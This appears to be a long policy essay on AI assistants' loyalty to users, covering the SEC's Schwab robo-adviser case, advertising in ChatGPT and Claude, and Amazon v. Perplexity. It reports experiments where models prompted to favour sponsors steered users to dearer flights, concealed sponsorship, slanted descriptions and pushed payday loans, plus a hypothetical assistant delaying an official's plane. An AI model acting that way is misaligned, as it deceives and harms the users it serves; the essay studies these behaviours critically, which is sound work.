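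Loyalty to the user also doesn't settle how an assistant should treat everyone else. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from Stuart Russell in which a user has promised the same evening to his wife, for their twentieth anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general. His assistant solves this by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's own values and manners, within some hard ethical limits, but they accept that unscrupulous people would still misuse it. Kolt would go further and make AI agents answer to wider social interests as well as to their users.

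Lange's duty of candour would require developers to announce material changes to an assistant in advance, explain them, allow a reasonable transition and, where the infrastructure permits, let users take their history elsewhere. This would make it easier for users to leave, and they could do so before a change took effect.

The company owes all these duties to its user, and they give her no claim on the hotel. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose digital credentials that would let a business check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised. At present an agent typically presents its user's login details, so the business cannot tell the agent from the user or refuse a request that exceeds the user's authority. With credentials, the hotel would know whom it was dealing with but could still refuse the booking.

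## Robo-advisers, which already owe their clients a fiduciary duty

In investment management, companies already owe a fiduciary duty when their software makes decisions for clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, defines robo-advisers as registered investment advisers that use algorithms to advise people online, often with limited human interaction (SEC, 2017). The SEC's case against Charles Schwab's robo-adviser is a rare example of how a duty of loyalty applies when software represents the client.

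### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

A new client of a robo-adviser first answers questions about her goals, when she will need the money and how much risk she can accept. The software uses her answers to choose one of several model portfolios, each with fixed proportions of stocks, bonds and cash. It buys investments in those proportions and trades again to restore them when prices move.

Suppose a client invests $100,000 with a robo-adviser in a model portfolio of 60% stocks, 30% bonds and 10% cash, and stocks then rise by 20% while nothing else changes. Her stocks are now worth $72,000 and her whole portfolio $112,000. To restore the original proportions, the software sells $4,800 of stocks, buys $3,600 of bonds and moves $1,200 into cash, without asking her first. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes robo-advice as a discretionary service, meaning that the client authorises the firm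 once to trade on her behalf. The software doesn't need a language model to do this, but like an AI agent it makes many decisions under one grant of authority.

The fiduciary duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. According to Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts New Interpretation of Fiduciary Duty* (2019), several Supreme Court rulings have recognised that the Act reflects a federal fiduciary standard for advisers. The duty falls on the firm, so the SEC never had to decide whether an algorithm can be loyal. According to Morgan Lewis's summary, SEC staff guidance from February 2017 recognises robo-advisers as fiduciaries and suggests how they can meet their obligations on disclosure, suitable advice and compliance.

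The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) sets out what the fiduciary duty contains. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel lists three parts of the duty of care. An adviser must learn enough about a client's circumstances to reasonably believe its advice is in her best interests, seek the best execution of her trades, and monitor performance throughout the relationship. A robo-adviser gathers much of this information through a questionnaire, so it could breach the duty of care by using a careless one, even if its software works perfectly.

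The duty of loyalty requires an investment adviser to "eliminate or make full and fair ..." all conflicts of interest (quoted in FindKnowDo, 2019). An adviser may therefore keep a conflict that it could easily remove, provided it discloses the conflict to clients fully and fairly. Lange proposes a stricter duty for the developers of AI assistants, who would have to eliminate any conflict they could.

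### The cash in Schwab's portfolios

Schwab launched its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, in 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. Each model portfolio held a set share of the client's money in cash. Schwab moved this cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

Clients could have accepted this arrangement if they had understood it. But according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab stated in its disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018 that the amount of cash was determined by a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology", and it promised to seek optimal returns. Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money for the same amount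 of risk. ThinkAdvisor (2022) reports that the SEC found Schwab had set the cash levels in advance, at between 6% and 29.4% of a portfolio, so that the bank would earn at least a minimum amount.

Three Schwab subsidiaries settled in June 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. They agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million (about $52 million in disgorged gains and interest, plus a $135 million penalty) and to hire an independent consultant to review the robo-adviser's disclosures, advertising and marketing. Michael Kitces, a financial adviser and blogger quoted by ThinkAdvisor, put the usual robo-adviser fee at about 0.25% a year and calculated that the payment equalled a year's revenue on roughly $75 billion of clients' money.

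Kitces's figure also makes it possible to estimate what the "free" service cost. The client with $100,000 keeps 10% of it, or $10,000, in cash, while someone who pays a 0.25% fee, or $250 a year, has the full amount invested. If the bank pays 1% on cash, holding the cash costs the first client $10,000 multiplied by the difference between the return on her other investments and 1%.

| Return on other investments | Effect of holding $10,000 in cash | Fee avoided | Net effect for the year |
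|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | −$500 | $250 | −$250 |
| 3.5% | −$250 | $250 | $0 |
| −10% | +$1,100 | $250 | +$1,350 |

If the investments returned 6% every year for ten years, she would end up with about $4,100 less than the client who paid the fee. To earn the $250 that an ordinary adviser would have charged, the bank would need to lend out her $10,000 at a rate 2.5 percentage points higher than the one it paid her.

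The figures depend heavily on where the money would otherwise have gone. Advisers who charge fees also hold some cash, and cash makes a portfolio less risky, so comparing it only with stocks is unfair. If the $10,000 would have gone into bonds returning 3%, the client gives up $200 and comes out slightly ahead of someone paying the fee. According to ThinkAdvisor, the SEC said Schwab's internal models showed that when other assets did better than cash, the cash reduced returns by about as much as an advisory fee would have. The product was therefore not obviously a worse deal than its rivals, but clients who believed they were paying nothing had no reason to compare them.

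### What the duty caught

The SEC charged Schwab with failing to disclose the conflict and did not treat the cash itself as a breach. Schwab could probably have kept the same cash percentages if it had said clearly that it chose them partly to guarantee its bank's income and that they would usually lower returns.

Enforcement was slow. The misleading disclosures ran from March 2015 to November 2018, and the SEC announced the settlement more than three and a half years after they ended. Schwab noted in a statement, excerpted in the Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*, that it had addressed the problems years earlier. A client who joined at the start waited over seven years for an order requiring compensation. Clients also filed a class action claiming that the cash had cost them as much as $500 million, but a federal court in California dismissed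 it the week before the settlement, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*.

The arrangement was partly public. In February 2015, before the period the SEC complained of, *Schwab tells the SEC its robo-advisor has a 30 basis-point fee* (Shidler, 2015) reported from Schwab's regulatory filing that up to 30% of clients' assets would go to Schwab's bank. The interest spread was the service's main source of revenue, and income from affiliates fully offset a nominal fee of 0.30%. According to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, clients also consented, by enrolling, to the transfer of their cash.

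So a diligent client could have learned that she held cash, where it went and that the bank profited from it, but not how Schwab had set the percentage or what its internal analyses predicted. Without those facts, she could not tell whether the cash was there to limit her risk or to make money for Schwab. In a 2017 bulletin, the SEC told investors to consider a robo-adviser's fees and its approach to investing, according to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Guidance Update And Investor Bulletin On Robo-Advisers*. A client who followed that advice would have found that Schwab charged no advisory fee and described its methodology as disciplined.

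The SEC got further because it had access to Schwab's records. Its staff examined and investigated the Schwab firms, and its findings rest on their internal data. This is encouraging for supporters of a fiduciary duty on AI companies, since the duty led to compensation. But the duty was enforced by a regulator with that access, in a field where advisers have to register.

### Whether disclosure protects clients

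Better disclosure would have satisfied the law in Schwab's case, but it might not have helped clients. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah find that virtually every policy meant to reduce the harm from conflicts of interest includes disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse in two ways. People who learn that an adviser is biased generally do not discount the advice enough. Advisers may also exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict, both because they feel morally licensed to do so once the other person has been warned and because, strategically, they expect that person to discount what they say.

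A made-up case shows how the two effects combine. An adviser who profits from high guesses tells a client that a jar holding $20 in coins holds $24. She believes him and overestimates by $4. If he has to disclose his incentive, he expects her to discount his figure, so he says $28 instead. She subtracts only $2 and guesses $26, so her error rises from $4 to $6.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, examines two mechanisms that lead advisers to give more biased advice: strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports a later experiment that added concern for reputation. Advisers informed clients about the values of coin jars and stood to gain if a client overvalued a particular jar. Deck and Tracy too conclude that compulsory disclosure can aggravate a conflict, but also that it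 may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition would have been little help against Schwab's cash, because anyone comparing prices saw a fee of zero next to a fee of 0.25%.

Other experiments have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020) review the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and acknowledge an argument that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the perverse effects outside the laboratory. But they think the favourable results often fail to carry over to real life, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped to produce the original findings, so he is not neutral, but the criticism fits robo-advice well because a portfolio with 10% in cash looks like ordinary prudence.

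The experiments studied human advisers, so their findings apply only partly to software. The managers who set a robo-adviser's cash levels might feel licensed to exaggerate, but an algorithm has no such feelings. The finding that people discount biased advice too little seems more relevant, and robo-advice makes this problem harder to correct. Someone who hears a biased estimate can adjust it, but a robo-adviser's client receives a finished portfolio. Even if she suspects it holds too much cash, she can usually do little except leave.

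Don Moore says in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that the real problem seems to be the conflicts of interest themselves, and that people should look more at eliminating them.

### The rule that the SEC proposed and withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed to require just that for conflicts that arise from technology (SEC, 2023). Advisers and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account) would have had to determine whether their use of certain technologies in dealing with investors put the firm's interests ahead of the investors'. If it did, they would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. They would also have had to write policies for doing so and keep records.

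The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) explains why disclosure might fail here. These systems interact with investors constantly, use large datasets and learn each person's preferences, so an accurate disclosure could be long and technical, and could change from day to day. A firm's chatbot and phone notifications can also spread a single conflicted recommendation to all its customers.

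Conflicts of interest can arise unintentionally. In one of the SEC's examples, an algorithm compares a firm's own funds with identical ones from rivals, but has up-to-date, lower costs only for the firm's funds. The algorithm then favours those funds, although nobody designed it to. The SEC thought that firms could measure such effects through tests, such as changing one element of a system and comparing the results. For Schwab, that might mean building the same client's portfolio with and without the bank's revenue target and comparing how much cash each version holds.

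The commission approved the proposal by three votes to two, along party lines. According to NAPA, the dissenting commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, called it overly broad and said it could slow innovation. Its breadth was also one of the industry's main complaints. The proposed rule covered any analytical or computational method that would "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct" investment-related behaviour or outcomes. Lawyers and others told ThinkAdvisor (2023) that this could include spreadsheets, and PLANADVISER reports that some commenters said the same of retirement calculators. The objection had force, because a firm would have had to check even a calculator that never favoured the firm and so needed no correction.

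Industry groups also objected to losing disclosure as an option. InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* describes a letter in which six trade associations argued that the rule would burden brokers most because it treated normal commissions as conflicts of interest. The signatories of a joint letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the proposal "fatally flawed" and doubted that the SEC had the statutory authority to adopt it. Consumer groups supported the rule.

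The law firm Ballard Spahr asked whether the rule was needed, since existing disclosure requirements might be able to police self-serving technology. The Schwab case, which the SEC cited in its proposal, supports both sides. The SEC won compensation under existing law. But the action concerned what Schwab had failed to tell clients, and the same law would have let a company that disclosed this information keep the same portfolios.

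In March 2024, a majority of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended narrowing the definitions in the SEC's predictive analytics proposal and putting more emphasis on disclosing conflicts of interest (Powell, 2024, *Investor Advisory Committee recommends scaling down SEC's predictive analytics proposal*). Some members voted against the recommendation because it moved the focus away from neutralising those conflicts.

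The SEC never adopted either version. In June 2025 it withdrew the proposal along with 13 others, stating in the withdrawal notice that it does not intend to issue final rules on any of them (SEC, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). Swan and Appelman note in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (2025) that any successor rule would need a new proposal and new public comment.

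The withdrawal left the older duties in place. A robo-adviser must still serve its clients' best interests, and it may still earn money from a conflict of interest that it fully and fairly discloses. Robinhood, by contrast, is a trading app on which customers pick their own investments. It told the SEC in 2021 that Regulation Best Interest, which governs brokers' recommendations, does not apply to its self-directed model. The withdrawn rule would have covered the notifications and design features that such apps can use to prompt customers to trade, whether or not they counted as advice.

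## Advertising and other conflicts of interest in AI assistants

An AI assistant that recommends flights or headphones can have the same kind of conflict of interest as Schwab's robo-adviser, but the company behind it does not owe its users an investment adviser's duty of loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the instruction, and the user may never learn of the lower price. A human representative who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

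AI companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that these aims are not enough unless they also cover loyalty. An agent that buys at $450 has completed its task, and may have done so without telling the user anything false.

The seller's deal could affect the buyer in four ways:

- A labelled advertisement: the assistant recommends the $425 offer, and a box marked "sponsored" underneath shows the $450 one.
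- A changed ranking: the assistant lists both offers but puts the $450 one first.
- A slanted argument: the assistant describes both offers, praises the $450 seller and warns that the $425 seller might deliver late.
- An omitted option: the assistant mentions only the $450 offer.

If an assistant changes the ranking of two options, the buyer can still compare their prices. If it slants its argument, she still has both prices but gets a biased account of what else matters. If it omits one option, she has nothing to compare. These differences matter only while she makes the final choice, because if the assistant does the buying, she sees a receipt for $450 in all three cases.

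### What companies have deployed

OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they will always be separate and clearly labelled, and that it will never sell users' data to advertisers. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February. By 11 August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

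OpenAI chooses an ad by matching what advertisers submit with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. Someone looking for recipes may see an ad for meal kits. OpenAI does not show ads to users it believes are under 18, or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but not conversations. OpenAI itself still uses conversations to select ads, and the proposed AI AGENT Act would restrict this kind of use.

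ChatGPT shows ads to users on the Free tier and on Go, its cheapest subscription. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. Go costs $8 a month and Plus, the cheapest subscription without ads, costs $20, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users*.

In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. One would expect these results if the ads were harmless, but also if they influenced people without their noticing. Outsiders cannot easily check that the answers are independent of the ads, because they would need to see how the model was trained and what instructions it was given.

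Ads may also become harder to distinguish from answers. OpenAI wrote in January that users might soon be able to question an ad directly before deciding whether to buy. Someone would then have to decide how the model responds when a user asks whether an advertised hotel is noisy. An answer that favours the advertiser would be slanted even if it were labelled as an ad.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, made the opposite pledge. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company promises to keep Claude free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations, because it wants Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests". The pledge does not remove every conflict of interest. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic pledges to keep Claude ad-free*, the company relies on subscriptions and business contracts, but is also exploring bookings and purchases that Claude would handle for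 users, and could earn money from them. Aguirre and colleagues wanted to remove the conflict that such commissions create.

Amazon sells advertising and runs a shop, so its assistants can have both kinds of conflict. In April 2025 it introduced an agent called Buy for Me. When Amazon does not stock a product, the agent can buy it from another company's website while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made this part of Alexa for Shopping, which recommends and buys products based on a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. Genasci Smith and colleagues at Stanford acknowledge that Buy for Me gives shoppers more choice and convenience, but argue that Amazon also has an incentive to keep them in the app, collect data on what they buy from competitors and steer them towards its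 advertisers. They do not claim to have found the agent steering anyone.

Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, report that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. They take this as evidence that the assistant works for Walmart. It may be, but people planning a large order have more reason to ask an assistant for help, so the comparison cannot show how much of the extra spending Sparky caused.

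Some conflicts of interest don't involve selling anything. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) suggests that Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, should remind users who ask about Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral about him.

### How models behave when told to favour a sponsor

A deployer can give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the user does not normally see. Researchers have used system prompts to test what models do when a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's. An early study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), found that chatbots told to include ads in their answers scored only about 2% lower on certain benchmarks. Ordinary quality tests might therefore miss the ads' influence.

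*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive of these experiments, which tested 23 models from seven families. The system prompt made each model a booking assistant for a travel site that earned commission from certain airlines, and encouraged but did not require the model to favour those airlines. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user (well off or poor), and chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial.

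The basic test gave each model two flights on comparable schedules, with the sponsored one costing about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, Qwen 3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Rewording the system prompt made no significant difference.

Models recommended the dearer flight to well-off users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49% of the time. To find out what drove the choice, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the commission, and fitted this equation to the results:

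log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × (commission in dollars)

Here α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is how much it responds to the cost to the user, and γ is how much it responds to the company's income. If the sponsored flight costs $750 more, the difference is 15% of the wealth of a user with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for a user with $200,000. A model with a high β will therefore recommend the more expensive flight far more often to the richer user. Most models responded to the user's wealth, and fewer responded consistently to the commission.

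Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this test on GPT-3.5 and found the same pattern. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The model behaved as if overcharging mattered only to people who would notice the loss. None of the usual standards for a representative supports this, because a rich traveller has no more reason than a poor one to pay double for a comparable flight.

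Better instructions can reduce the problem, but not reliably. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsor less often, but many still did so. Even with this instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often chose the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A company that wants its assistant to serve users would have to test the particular model it uses.

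A further experiment tested whether models would bring up a sponsored alternative when the user asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Every model did so in at least some trials. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in all of them, and GPT-5.1 in 81% to 94%, depending on the user and the reasoning setting. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but some models described the sponsored one more favourably. Since they assigned sponsors at random, an impartial assistant should favour the sponsored flight at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast favoured it about 95% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never.

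When models brought up the sponsored flight, they left out its price in 21% of cases on average and did not disclose the sponsorship in 65%. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever slanted its descriptions, but it did not disclose the sponsorship about 98% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also asked models to solve maths problems while promoting paid study services. All of them solved the problems rather than withholding help to sell a service, but Grok 4.1 Fast still recommended one in 47% of its replies. The most worrying test involved a user in financial trouble, with payday lenders as the sponsors. The system prompt told models to promote the lenders only where necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models shown in the results recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in at most 1% of trials, which shows that a model can follow a sponsor's instructions in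 general and still refuse to promote something harmful.

### How far to trust these rates

Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. They ran 100 trials per model in each experiment. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%, so the effect is not limited to the models Wu and colleagues chose.

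The exact rates are less certain. Both teams used another language model to judge the replies, and the choice of judge made a large difference. For the same replies from the open-weight models, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. In an early attempt, the judge used up its output limit on hidden reasoning and returned no verdicts, which made the sponsored rate look like 4.7%. The results varied even more for concealment. One judge classified 5% of replies as hiding the sponsorship and the other two classified about a third that way, so the finding that models often hide sponsorship depends on what counts as hiding it.

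Maier and colleagues got the payday-loan results by searching the replies for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so these results do not depend on a judge. All 200 replies from the OpenAI models and 958 of the 1,000 from the other models contained at least one match. But the search would also count a warning against such loans. The team inspected 30 replies and estimated that negative mentions inflate the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support so precise a figure.

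The team also tested a short request that users could add to their own messages, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open-weight models and zero for the OpenAI models. Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to ask for a table would be the most effective response.

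That conclusion goes further than the experiment does. The request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone, without a table, cut the rate to 2.4% for the open-weight models. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from stating a clear criterion. People who care about price, noise and location can't state a single criterion as easily. The model in this experiment also saw both flights. If the company behind an assistant removes the $425 offer before the model sees it, a neutral table will contain only the $450 one.

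Most of the tested models have since been replaced, but commercial influence can still affect newer ones. *CAVEAT* (September 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, in a simulated shop. Sponsored placement cut the model's rate of choosing the best product from 100% to 63% of purchases. The influence came from the shop's pages, whereas Wu and colleagues put it in the assistant's instructions.

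The experiments show that a deployer could often slant an assistant's advice with a few sentences in the system prompt, without retraining the model. They don't show that any company does this. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and if OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT receives no such instructions.

### Whether users notice

A biased recommendation does less harm if people notice the bias. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

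Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
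| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People chose sponsored books about as often when a chatbot listed them first as when they used a search engine. Telling the chatbot to argue for those books more than doubled the share of people who chose one. The results did not differ significantly among the five models. Only 22% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although those who did usually identified the sponsored books correctly.

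The chatbots rarely invented facts. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, praised it and related it to the reader's tastes. They attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the others. This is a correlation, because the models chose their tactics in response to each conversation. Checking a recommendation for false claims would rarely reveal the bias, which lies mainly in what the chatbot leaves out about the other books.

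The share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points with "Sponsored" labels, but the drop was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues infer that labels are far from sufficient. The result does not show that labels are useless, because the researchers planned the sample to detect differences of about ten points and ran the labelled version some weeks after the unlabelled one. More than half of the participants who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book, which fits the earlier findings on human advisers.

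After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as genuine conviction. But roughly two-thirds of all participants took the dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average, so few seem to have wanted their books much, however they had chosen them.

The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In the three versions with persuasion, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. This resembles Christman's test, in which a person reflects on how she came by a desire. Most people passed the test and did not mind that a chatbot had led them to an inexpensive novel. The study does not show whether they would react the same way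 if the chatbot had led them to a mortgage, or if they had relied on the same assistant for years.

### The UK regulator's concerns

In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition and consumer regulator, published an analysis of AI agents. According to Futurism, it concludes that people will need to be able to trust that agents are not steering them towards worse outcomes, and that both errors and manipulation become more likely as people let agents do more unsupervised. The CMA thinks that agents which adapt closely to each user may increase the risk of manipulation, especially if they "optimise for engagement, conversion, or other commercial objectives". (Conversion means turning visitors into buyers.)

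The CMA also warns that algorithms can manipulate consumers without anyone at the company deciding that they should. The experiments with system prompts do not cover this, because they all begin with an explicit instruction. An assistant trained to maximise completed purchases might learn that people buy more readily when it doesn't mention a cheaper rival. Salvi and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could examine system prompts as well as models' behaviour. The prompt would show no sign of this omission, so auditors would have to compare the assistant's recommendations with the options it passed over.

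American regulators already have some power over these practices. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective while ordering it by payment, and that it brought a complaint against the website LendEDU in 2020. The FTC's guidelines also call for disclosing connections that could affect how much weight people give an endorsement. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should in theory apply to AI agents, but say it is unclear how regulators will enforce them when an agent acts without the consumer's direct involvement. The FTC's cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product can do.

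### The argument from free access

The main defence of advertising is that it funds access for people who cannot or will not pay. OpenAI points out that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and that serving them is expensive. This is a serious objection to Aguirre and colleagues' preference for assistants that users pay for.

It works best for labelled ads, because a user can see the ad, ignore it and read an answer that the advertiser did not influence. She then knows roughly what she is giving up in return for the service. The book experiment offers some indirect support, since showing sponsored books first had little effect as long as the chatbot described all the books neutrally. However, the experiment did not test OpenAI's format, which places a labelled ad below an independent answer.

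Free access can also justify letting payment affect rankings, if users know about it and can see the other options. Search engines and shops have long worked this way. Free access is a much weaker defence of slanted arguments, which may bring in more money than labelled ads but work by making users misjudge what they are buying. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment did little to correct this. Users who accept an assistant that shows ads also haven't necessarily agreed to have it play down the alternatives.

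The defence also has to consider that the burden of ads falls on people who use the free version, many of whom have little money. Wu and colleagues argue that an assistant with ads may be worth considerably less to its users than one without them, which reduces the benefit of making it free. Ads for payday loans are the extreme case. OpenAI's rules on sensitive topics would prevent them if debt counted as a sensitive topic, but the examples OpenAI gives are health, mental health and politics. Erickson says an assistant should disclose any funding from payday lenders when a user asks about loans, and may decline to answer if the conflict of interest is harmful enough.

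Omitting options is the hardest practice to defend, because users cannot tell how much money it costs them. The buyer who gets the $450 offer may believe the assistant was free, but she loses $25, more than a month of ChatGPT without ads would have cost her.

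## Amazon v. Perplexity and whether a platform may refuse a person's agent

Web engineers call a browser a "user agent" because it requests pages for the person using it. Each request includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. When someone opens a shop's website in Chrome, the shop treats that person, not Google, as the visitor.

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, works much like Chrome but has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon at the user's request. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and sued when the Assistant did so anyway. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the case produced the first federal appeals court ruling on how the law against unauthorised computer access applies to AI agents. The case also bears on whether a business must deal with the AI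 agent a customer has chosen as their representative.

### How the Assistant shops

Suppose a user asks the Assistant for wireless headphones under $100. Her browser, which runs on her computer, requests the search results from Amazon and displays them. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which analyse it and send back an instruction, such as to open the third listing. The Assistant carries out the instruction, the browser requests the new page, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions (excerpted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*).

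Some of this happens inside the user's password-protected account, where Amazon keeps her address, payment details and past orders. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

### The user's permission and Amazon's

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation it had, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

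On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order required Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. Chesney delayed the order for a week to let Perplexity appeal, and by 17 March the Ninth Circuit had suspended it, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported.

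On Chesney's reasoning, an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned similarly in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures sent messages on Facebook for people who had shared their login details with it. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their credentials. A company that continues after receiving a cease-and-desist letter is accessing the platform without authorisation. Amazon had sent Perplexity such a letter.

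*Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon's appeal brief called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law. According to the legal-technology company HaystackID, Amazon compared the Assistant to an efficient human shopper who takes directions from Perplexity's servers, which would make the access Perplexity's. Perplexity replied that none of its computers had ever entered Amazon's, and that any intention to enter an account was the user's. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. A news report on the investor site Stockopedia also quotes his remark that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

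### What the Ninth Circuit decided

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that access means entering a computer system or part of one. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool and not a person, so it is the user who enters, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but the court held that this alone does not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

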